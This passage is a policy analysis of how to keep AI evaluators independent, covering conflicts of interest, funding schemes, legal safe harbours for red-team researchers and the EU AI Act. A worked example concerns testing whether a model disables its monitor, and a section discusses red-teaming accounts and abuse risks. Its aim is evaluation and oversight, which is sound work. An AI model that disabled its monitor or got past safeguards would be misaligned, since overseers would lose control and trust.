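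The wording also supports the complaint about competitors, since section 2.2 covers only the company that provides the system. If OpenAI controlled an evaluator that tested Anthropic's models, the evaluator would have to disclose OpenAI's shares in it but could still meet the condition on control. This is probably the easiest gap to close, because the Forum could add "or its direct competitors" to section 2.2, as it already has in the question about staff.

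The complaint about relatives and donors is that the questions are too narrow. The general duty to disclose potential conflicts could cover shares owned by a sister or a donor, but an evaluator might not know about a donor's investments, or might reasonably think they are none of its business. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the influence of future access. No disclosure rule could fully solve that problem, because almost every evaluator of unreleased models has it.

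People involved in the Forum contacted Bak-Coleman after the November post and pointed to AEF-1 as their answer. The December post, published on 3 December, replies to that answer. METR's policy is broader than the checklist. METR says it mitigates conflicts where it can and discloses the rest. According to the November post, the policy tells staff to write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This test covers job offers, relatives and donors without naming them, but METR applies it to itself.

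### What journals and medical panels do differently

*PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission. A researcher who left OpenAI three years ago would therefore have to disclose that job in a paper that evaluated an OpenAI model. The *Nature* journals also ask authors about jobs they expect to take with any organisation that could gain or lose financially from the paper, which would cover a pending offer.

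Many medical journals use a disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. It covers grants, consulting fees, shares, and free equipment or services, generally from the previous 36 months, and ends with an open question about other interests, financial or not. Under the committee's policy, rivalries and strongly held beliefs can also create conflicts, which is relevant to AI evaluation because many people in the field have firm opinions about catastrophic risk.

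Like AEF-1, these journals mostly publish authors' conflicts of interest instead of banning authors who have them. Their main advantages over AEF-1 are that their questions are broader and cover several past years.

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology go further because their panels tell doctors how to treat patients. A tie to a company counts as relevant if the company makes a product discussed in the guideline or a competing one. Panel members with a relevant tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects. The associations have long required the chair and most members to have no relevant ties.

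If an evaluator reports that a model answered 150 of 200 published questions correctly, other people can repeat the test, so disclosing conflicts of interest may be enough, as with a journal article. If it concludes from secret evidence that a model poses little catastrophic risk, readers depend on its judgement, much as patients depend on the judgement of a medical guideline panel. It would make sense to keep people with serious conflicts from deciding such conclusions, even if they help gather the evidence.

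### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original mathematics problems. The problems were so hard that the best models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. On the same day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support for the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems had not known about that support.

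OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from revealing the funding or OpenAI's access until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set of problems so that it could check models itself.

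In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and the model scored about 10%. Epoch pointed out that OpenAI might have got its higher score by using a more powerful setup, more computing or a different selection of problems, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But many people were already suspicious when the lower score appeared, because the ties between the two organisations had been secret.

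If AEF-1 had existed at the time, section 2.2 might not have forbidden the arrangement, since paying for one benchmark is different from controlling the organisation that builds it. But section 2.4 would have required Epoch to disclose the funding when it published results, which it could not have done while the contract kept the funding secret. Evaluators therefore need to secure the right to disclose before they sign, because they have very little bargaining power afterwards.

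The arrangement could have affected scores even if no one trained on the answers. Engineers who have seen the problems know which areas of mathematics appear most often and can improve their model in those areas first. An evaluator has to keep control of the questions to prevent this, even if it discloses its funding.

### Anthropic's investment in Goodfire

In April 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, invested in Goodfire, which is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Goodfire disclosed the investment when it announced a $50 million funding round. Neither Goodfire in that announcement nor OpenAI in its announcement of the assessment said whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

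As an investor in Goodfire, Anthropic could benefit if Goodfire found problems in OpenAI's models. OpenAI might also worry that its technical secrets would reach Anthropic. Both risks may be minor if Anthropic owns only a small share of Goodfire and has no seat on its board. The investment was public, so OpenAI could have known about it when it chose Goodfire.

If Anthropic still holds the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them to comply with AEF-1 but could continue the work. Under the heart association's approach, Goodfire could contribute evidence but not decide the conclusions, because of its tie to a competitor.

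Goodfire may also have had a reason to please OpenAI while OpenAI was reportedly considering buying it. For an evaluator's owners, a possible takeover is like a job offer for the whole company, but AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment would not cover it. This tie and Anthropic's investment may influence different people on different questions, so they do not necessarily cancel out.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly to help researchers monitor and debug training, so disclosure is probably enough for most of it. If the work ever produced a public comparison of OpenAI's safety with Anthropic's, it would be wise to let another evaluator draw the conclusion.

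### Job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's autumn assessment of how fast AI was accelerating research at Anthropic involved a subtler conflict. One of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. As Bak-Coleman points out, METR still answered "No" on its checklist to AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate because the evaluator was only discussing a job.

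METR disclosed in the full report that a team member had turned down a job at Anthropic, but left this out of its answer to that question. Turning the job down removed the conflict only from that point on. The person might have read ambiguous evidence more charitably while still interested in the job.

The published findings show no obvious sign of this. On the same day, METR published its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold. But an alarming finding is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and news of faster progress could please investors as well as worry regulators.

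A fuller disclosure would state when the job talks began and ended, which parts of the assessment the person worked on, and whether a colleague without the conflict checked that work. Evaluators could also ask staff to report job talks as soon as they start, which would let the organisation move the person to another project before the talks affect any conclusions.

### Can a small field manage without former insiders?

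Defenders of the Forum's members can reply that a field of a few hundred specialists is too small for strict rules. Many of the people who understand how frontier models are built learned it at the companies that build them. A former OpenAI engineer may know which records to ask for and which official explanations don't make sense. If evaluators turned such people away, they would reduce one source of bias but might miss more problems.

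This is a good argument for hiring former insiders, but it doesn't justify leaving their previous jobs out of reports. Adding a sentence of disclosure takes almost no effort and does not reduce the supply of experts. The argument has more force against rules that would bar former insiders from doing evaluations.

How many specialists a rule about past employment excludes depends on whether it also covers the former employer's competitors. Suppose the field has 300 specialists, and 100 of them worked for one of five frontier developers in the past four years, 20 at each. A rule that barred people from assessing their former employer would exclude 20 of the 300 from any particular assessment, while one that also barred them from assessing its competitors would exclude all 100. Evaluators could probably adopt the narrower rule for now and apply the broader one only to people who still own shares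 in a competitor.

Evaluators can also train new people. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that METR had hired excellent researchers, including some from top PhD programmes, and given full-time jobs to some of its strongest contractors. New recruits need time to learn how a frontier developer works, so they will not replace former insiders immediately. But the shortage should become a weaker excuse as the field grows.

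Evaluators find it harder to separate their funding from the technology industry than their staff. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, an academic study of the field, acknowledges support from Good Ventures, which a co-founder of Facebook and his wife set up, and from Schmidt Sciences, which a former head of Google and his wife founded. One contributor has a Microsoft fellowship. The study also had public funding, and readers can judge its ties because the acknowledgements disclose them. A rule excluding everyone whose funding came from a technology fortune would exclude many evaluators and a lot of academic research.

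### A worked case

Suppose a nonprofit evaluator with a yearly budget of $4 million checks a developer's claim that its new model never disables its monitor. It has four ties to the developer:

- One of the four people on the project left the developer eight months ago and has sold all their shares in it.
- A donor who provides 30% of the evaluator's budget owns shares in the developer.
- The developer has given the evaluator $400,000 in free computing credits.
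- The evaluator hopes to win a second contract next year.

The table compares AEF-1 with the rules of the heart association and the College of Cardiology, treating the evaluator's conclusion like a recommendation in a medical guideline. Those rules cover ties from the previous 12 months and have long treated a tie as relevant if a person could reasonably expect to gain financially or professionally from the outcome.

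| Tie | AEF-1 | The heart association's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recent employee | No specific question, since the person does not work for both at once | May discuss the evidence but not vote on the conclusion |
| Donor's shares | No specific question, and the donor is not the developer | Probably no effect, because the rules concern panel members and their households |
| Free credits | Probably not financial control, at a tenth of the budget; the evaluator should disclose them | Probably count as support from an affected company |
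| Second contract | No specific question | Could exclude everyone whose job or pay might benefit |

Under AEF-1, the evaluation can go ahead. An evaluator that reads the standard narrowly might disclose only the credits, while one that takes the general duty seriously would disclose all four ties. Both could call the work independent, and a reader comparing their reports might wrongly conclude that the more open evaluator had more conflicts.

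The medical rules would have a much more drastic effect. If everyone at the evaluator stands to gain from a second contract, nobody there could vote on the conclusion. A guideline panel can recruit members from other hospitals, but an evaluator normally has only its own staff. It could gather the evidence itself and ask outside reviewers with no ties to the developer to interpret it. If such reviewers were too hard to find, the evaluator could rule out a second contract for a year, though this would reduce its income.

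The choice of look-back period would also change the result. If the former employee had left 18 months ago, the heart association's 12-month rule would no longer apply, but *PNAS* would still require disclosure. The medical rules and AEF-1's specific questions probably wouldn't cover the donor. Medical journals ask who funded a study, but not usually what else the funder owns. Evaluators would therefore have to do more than medical journals require to meet Bak-Coleman's objection about donors, perhaps by asking every large donor about its investments in AI companies and publishing the answers.

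The evaluator can reduce the other conflicts without giving up the project. The former employee can explain how the developer's monitoring works, but should not grade transcripts or approve the conclusion. The developer can promise not to withdraw the credits before the report comes out. The evaluator can disclose all four ties next to its main finding.

How much the remaining ties matter depends on the evidence. Suppose the results match the earlier example, with 10 clear failures and 30 unclear transcripts in 200 trials. The developer claimed that the model never disables its monitor, and one clear failure disproves that. If the evaluator publishes the 10 transcripts, even a reader who distrusts everyone involved can check them. But if the developer had claimed a failure rate below 12%, whether the claim was true would depend on how the evaluator read the 30 unclear transcripts. People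 with no ties to the developer should then grade those transcripts, without knowing which result the developer wants.

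## Who should choose, pay and legally protect evaluators?

Outside graders can settle a disputed result only if the people who choose and pay them have no stake in it. An experiment with pollution auditors in India and a large body of medical research give some idea of how much the payer matters.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict because auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

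Factories paid only about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) concluded that auditors often did not take all the readings they reported.

Together with the regulator, they ran a two-year experiment on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, got new terms:

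- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year the pool paid for accuracy, with 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

The other factories kept the old system, and near the end the researchers repeated some of the readings there too. Auditors under the old system had reported 7% of factories over the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but in the repeat readings 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new terms cut that figure by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more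 honestly when the pool paid them, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors.

The factories on the new terms also polluted less than the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for extreme violations. A factory slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up. The average also depends on a few very high readings. The researchers believe these are genuine, but when they capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

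The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes work best together, because a factory that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, and an auditor whom nobody rechecks can collect the flat fee and still take a bribe. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had an effect of their own.

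Gujarat later changed its audit scheme in response, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's 2025 national rules adopt only part of the design. They assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, and forbid ties between auditors and the industries they audit. But Mongabay India notes that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest arising from payment, and leave fees to central government guidelines.

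The 80% figure is not a forecast for AI, because many of Gujarat's auditors appear to have invented readings and there is no comparable evidence about AI evaluators. Pollution is also easier to recheck than some of what AI evaluators assess. A second evaluator can rerun a benchmark, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control. Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

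The old system's failure is probably the more useful lesson. Gujarat already had certificates, rotation and penalties for false reports, but its auditors still misreported. A government that accredits AI evaluators but lets developers choose and pay them would rely on much the same safeguards.

### Sponsored research in medicine

The medical evidence covers far more studies, but nobody assigned sponsors to them at random. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, drew on 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funding source.

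| Outcome | Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment worked | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17–1.37 |
| The overall conclusion was favourable | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19–1.51 |
| Results on harms were favourable | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64–2.93 |
| The conclusion agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 times as likely | 0.70–0.98 |

If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a treatment worked, the first row implies that about 64 out of 100 industry-funded ones would. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first row as moderate and for the second as low. The third row is based on only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference.

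Newer evidence is consistent with this. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Both groups had some industry money, so the comparison does not show what the results would have been without it.

Companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, so part of the gap may exist because those drugs really are better. Cochrane's reviewers still concluded that industry bias exists.

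AI evaluators have fewer standard safeguards, so they could be easier to influence, though the medical figures cannot show by how much. The fourth row suggests that when a developer has paid for an evaluation, readers should compare the numbers in the body of the report with the wording of its summary.

### Four ways to pay

| Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | What bias remains | Who bears the cost |
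|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | The developer | The evaluator wants another contract | The developer, and perhaps its customers |
| Donors | The evaluator picks its projects, but the developer decides whom to admit | The need for future access, and the donors' own interests | Donors |
| Government | A public agency | Political pressure, and dependence on developers where testing is voluntary | Taxpayers |
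| A pooled fund | The body that runs the fund | Influence over that body, and a preference for established evaluators | Developers, jointly |

Direct payment by the developer is the easiest to arrange, and a rich developer can pay for a great deal of work. But the developer can also shop around for a favorable evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one could try another. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

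Paying evaluators in advance makes them a little more independent of their clients. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to upfront fees, so that clients could not withhold payment until they saw the rating. An AI evaluator could ask for the same terms, but it would still know that a harsh report might lose it the next contract. Selling other services to the same client makes this conflict of interest worse. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there.

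Evaluators funded by donors don't need to charge developers a fee, but developers still control their access, as is the case for METR. Koivula and Tlaie also call philanthropic money unpredictable and too scarce to support the whole field. Both donors and evaluators' staff can have ties to AI companies.

Government money is steadier in some countries than in others. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. Kalkar and colleagues add that funding restrictions and salary caps can hamper public bodies. Salary caps matter a good deal because an agency must compete with AI companies for staff. But a government, unlike a donor, can order a developer to cooperate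 if the legislature gives it the power.

### Pooled funds, compulsory and voluntary

In a pooled system, developers pay into a fund and another body chooses the evaluators. Industries have paid for inspection together before. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect boilers. It grew into the TÜV system, which now inspects cars and medical devices.

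The main proposals for AI differ on whether developers would have to take part. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a voluntary fund that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would start and an independent nonprofit would run. The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and be funded by developers who opt in. Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to pay, just as US law requires public companies to fund the board that oversees their auditors.

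A voluntary scheme could start sooner, but the developers with the most to hide could stay out. Even under Gujarat's compulsory scheme, around 30% of the factories in the experiment submitted no audit in a given year, although the regulator could close them for it. Some of these factories had closed or did not need an audit, but Duflo and colleagues found signs that, under the old system, especially dirty factories were among those that did not report. Reluctant companies could avoid an opt-in scheme much more easily.

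A voluntary fund also depends on its contributors' continued goodwill. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. But the board still relies on Meta for top-ups, so Kalkar and colleagues treat the trust as only a partial model.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They calculated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. By comparison, Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year on average, in its partnership with Accenture. A fund at the proposed rate could pay for many specialist tests but probably not for large teams inside every developer.

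### How a fund could assign the work

Kalkar and colleagues describe a process in which one body would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, then select and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator, and a public body would approve its budget.

For each job, qualified evaluators would submit a plan describing the tests they would run and the evidence they would need. The administrator would reject plans that were technically weak or insecure, then compare prices among the rest. If several evaluators were suitable, it could rotate the work among them. The developer could object that the chosen evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but could not pick a replacement. The evaluator would be entitled to payment after completing agreed stages, whatever it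 found.

This design is much like the Gujarat experiment but differs on price. Gujarat's pool paid a flat fee, partly because competition had pushed prices below the cost of honest work. Evaluators bidding for AI contracts might likewise promise fewer tests or cheaper staff. Kalkar and colleagues' initial quality check should catch the worst bids, but a fixed fee for each type of evaluation would protect quality better.

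The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations. An evaluator that did ten jobs a year, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, would have an 89% chance of at least one recheck. But large AI evaluations take months, and an evaluator might do only two a year. Its chance of a recheck would then be 36%, and the fund would have to recheck about two thirds of all jobs to raise that chance to 90%. Rechecking part of every large evaluation, such as one important test and a sample of the transcripts, would make more sense.

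Gujarat's accuracy payments would be harder to copy for AI evaluation. The pool there rewarded auditors whose readings matched the repeat readings. Two AI evaluators with the same blind spot would also match, and an evaluator who found something new might lose money because the second team had missed it. A fund could safely reward accurate scoring on tasks with known answers, but for less settled questions it should pay for the work and publish any disagreement between evaluators.

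Random assignment also needs enough qualified candidates. If six evaluators can test a model's knowledge of virology and four have ties to the developer, the administrator has only two to choose from. By contrast, Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Until there are more AI evaluators in each specialty, a fund could assign work by rotation and pay a second evaluator to review the conclusions.

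### What evaluators can be sued or banned for

A fund can protect an evaluator's income but not its accounts or its right to publish. The main legal risks depend on whether the evaluator has the developer's permission. The table mostly describes US law.

| Risk | Who mainly faces it | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the terms of service, which can lead to a ban or a lawsuit | Uninvited researchers | A waiver for research |
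| Computer-misuse law, if the developer says the access was unauthorised | Uninvited researchers | Written permission to test |
| Copyright law, if a test gets around a technical lock on protected material | Uninvited researchers | A promise not to sue, or an official exemption |
| Breach of a confidentiality agreement | Invited evaluators | An agreed right to publish and to warn authorities |
| A lawsuit meant to punish criticism | Anyone who publishes | Laws that let courts dismiss such cases early |
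| Prosecution for generating illegal material | Anyone who tests for it | Action by the government |

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies. They found that the terms of service generally prohibited methods needed for safety research, such as getting past a model's safeguards. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied protected work. The company gave no warning, reason or refund, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars.

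The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law on hacking, lets a company sue someone who enters a computer without permission or goes beyond the access allowed. It is uncertain how the law applies to a customer who tricks a chatbot. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it was not written with tests for bias or harmful advice in mind.

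Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption for testing AI systems, but the Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

A lawsuit can do damage even if it fails. In 2023 the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X relied partly on its terms of service and computer-misuse law. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that the suit was about punishing the defendants for their speech, and X appealed. A small AI evaluator might not be able to pay lawyers for that long.

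These risks can change what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues describe fellow researchers who choose milder tests, or share findings only with friends, because they are unsure what a company will tolerate. These accounts come from informal conversations among people who already do this work, so they can't show how common the problem is, and they leave out anyone the risks deterred altogether.

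Invited evaluators have permission to test, but the developer can retaliate by ending the arrangement. Koivula and Tlaie propose sanctions for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for reporting interference. California's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees, so they would not help invited evaluators.

A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would go further and make licensed evaluators immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This would stop a developer from suing over an honest but damaging report. It might also stop a hospital from suing an evaluator whose careless work led the hospital to buy a dangerous product. Immunity only from developers' claims would protect evaluators' independence while still letting others sue over careless work.

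### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two public promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claim under copyright law, and waive any terms of service that prohibit the research. If someone else sued, the company would make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

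Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. It would not be allowed to limit research merely because the findings might hurt its business.

In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems the policy covers, avoid harming users, and report flaws promptly. They would normally keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If a test exposed someone's personal data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

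The promises would mean little if the company could decide for itself who was acting in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" on that question in their policies. The strongest part of the proposal is that someone else, ultimately a court, could decide.

Companies have moved some way towards a safe harbour. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the limits were still unclear. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour. But a few months later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in a memo that few companies had kept their 2023 White House promise to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI's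 *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research* also says that none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that any organisation can adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised and not to take legal action over it. CyberScoop reports that they also promise to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work. A standard text saves researchers from interpreting a different policy for each company, but it protects them only at companies that have adopted it. Before testing, a researcher should save a dated copy of the policy and check that it covers the system and the kind of harm in question.

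No company can promise protection from criminal law. In some places it is illegal to generate certain images for any purpose, even to test whether a model will produce them. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbours of their own.

### Could a safe harbour protect attackers?

Longpre and colleagues say legal protection depends on what people do, so someone who wants instructions for a weapon couldn't get it just by claiming to be a safety researcher. An attacker who never reported a flaw, or used it to harm someone, would have broken the rules and could still face a lawsuit or prosecution.

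This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because courts judge conduct after the event, but it works less well for the technical one. A company that sees an account ask 300 questions about making a virus more contagious must decide within minutes whether to block it, and an appeal three weeks later cannot take back the answers. The objection has also grown stronger since 2024, because current models can give more useful help.

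A company could reduce the problem by setting different rules for different risks. For tests of bias, privacy or bad medical advice, it could leave accounts open and investigate complaints afterwards. For tests involving biological weapons or serious hacking, researchers could get approval in advance from a university or another trusted body, which would give them traceable accounts and take responsibility for any misuse. Longpre and colleagues propose such intermediaries for research in general, partly because companies may favour researchers they know or agree with.

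Advance approval would spoil some tests, such as a test of how well a company catches abusive customers, because a labelled research account would reveal the test. The intermediary could instead keep a confidential record of the account, the dates and the planned prompts, and show it to the company only after the company suspends the account. The researcher could use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous questions, so that nothing harmful would be released if the company's monitors failed.

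### Who lacks money, access and protection

Most of these proposals assume an evaluator that already has staff, computers and a lawyer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines evaluators who often have much less. It cites a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. All twelve of the African projects it studied depended on temporary resources, and none reported access to unreleased versions of a company's private models or to those models' internals. The table shows how four of the projects worked within these limits.

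| Project | What it tested | Resources | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | Speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | A charitable grant that paid for about 20 hours of chip time | Cost |
| SAfriSenti, South Africa | How well models recognise positive and negative opinions in African languages | University computers, some rented computing and no outside funding | Reliance on volunteers |
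| IrokoBench | Language models in African languages | Five separate short-term sources | Each source had its own application and time limit |
| Uhura | Scientific knowledge and truthfulness in African languages | Free credits from OpenAI, one of the companies it tested | No documented right to renew them |

The first two projects were the most independent, even though SAfriSenti had very little money, because they didn't depend on anything an AI company could withdraw. A Spanish-led study used ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries and ran on a single consumer graphics card, so expensive hardware is not always the obstacle. The African co-authors had collected the images, while others designed the evaluation and did the analysis.

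Governments divide the work unequally too. The international network of safety institutes has published three joint tests, and the institutes that led each test also ran the models. Of the ten members, only Kenya and Canada have no record of running a model in any of the tests. Canada is a rich country, so poverty cannot be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either institute wanted a larger role.

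This division of work may affect the results. In the joint test of AI agents, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had Kiswahili speakers who could spot the graders' mistakes, but the scoring tools belonged to the exercise's leaders. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, had no institute in the network. The records do not prove that dividing the work differently would have prevented the errors, but doing so would have given Kenya the means to correct them and repeat the test.

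*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* recommends giving each participant direct access to the models, control over at least one part of a joint test, and funding for several years. A pooled fund could pay for this. Kalkar and colleagues would set aside part of their proposed fund for training, shared methods and new evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie's fund would require a track record, which makes sense for dangerous tests but could keep the money going to the same organisations. A fund could avoid this by pairing a new evaluator with an experienced one for its first few jobs and letting the newcomer run some of the tests.

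The framework in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* does not cover legal protection. The safe harbour proposal fills only part of that gap for researchers outside the United States, because Longpre and colleagues wrote its template promises around American statutes. A company could promise not to sue a researcher in Nairobi, but that promise would not bind Kenyan prosecutors, who enforce Kenya's own computer-misuse law. The researcher would need advice from a local lawyer, which a grant that covers only computing would not pay for.

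## What does the law require of evaluators, and who certifies them?

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but it has no register of auditors. California will register auditors from 2029, but it does not require any frontier developer to hire one. The table shows the main enacted laws as of early December 2026.

| Law | What it does | Test of independence | Penalties | Main dates |
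|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Obliges developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them; the Code adds outside evaluators | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | For developers, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Obliges large developers to hire an auditor | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; pay does not depend on results | For developers, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
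| California AB 1405 | Makes auditors register and sets rules for them | No interest or relationship likely to impair independence | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate expert verifiers, whom nobody has to hire | No operational or management dependence; pay does not depend on results | Suspension or loss of designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
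| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Tries out a small verification scheme | None in the official summary | None in the official summary | 1 July 2027 |

### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious harm on a European scale. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

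Article 55 of the EU AI Act does not mention outside evaluators, but the European Commission considers them a key part of assessing and reducing risk. The Code of Practice of July 2025 gives the details. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused and must show compliance another way.

Developers that signed must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days, finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the developer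 must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

While the Code was still a draft, Soder and Oueslati (2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that outside assessment should be the default, with an exemption only after a four-week search for assessors. The final Code is close to this but adds an exemption for similarly safe models. The search exemption is weak because a developer could offer two days of access and no money, attract no applicants, and truthfully report that it had found nobody.

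The Code also requires developers to give some independent evaluators free access to models after release. Developers must not retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators follow certain rules, such as those on users' data. A developer can normally delay publication by at most 30 working days. This gives evaluators much of the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but only at companies that signed the Code.

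### The Commission's own tests

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine compliance. It can also evaluate one to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that supports enforcement. The Commission can demand access, including to source code, whereas METR and Apollo have to negotiate for it. A developer that refuses the Commission access risks the same maximum fine as one that breaches Article 55.

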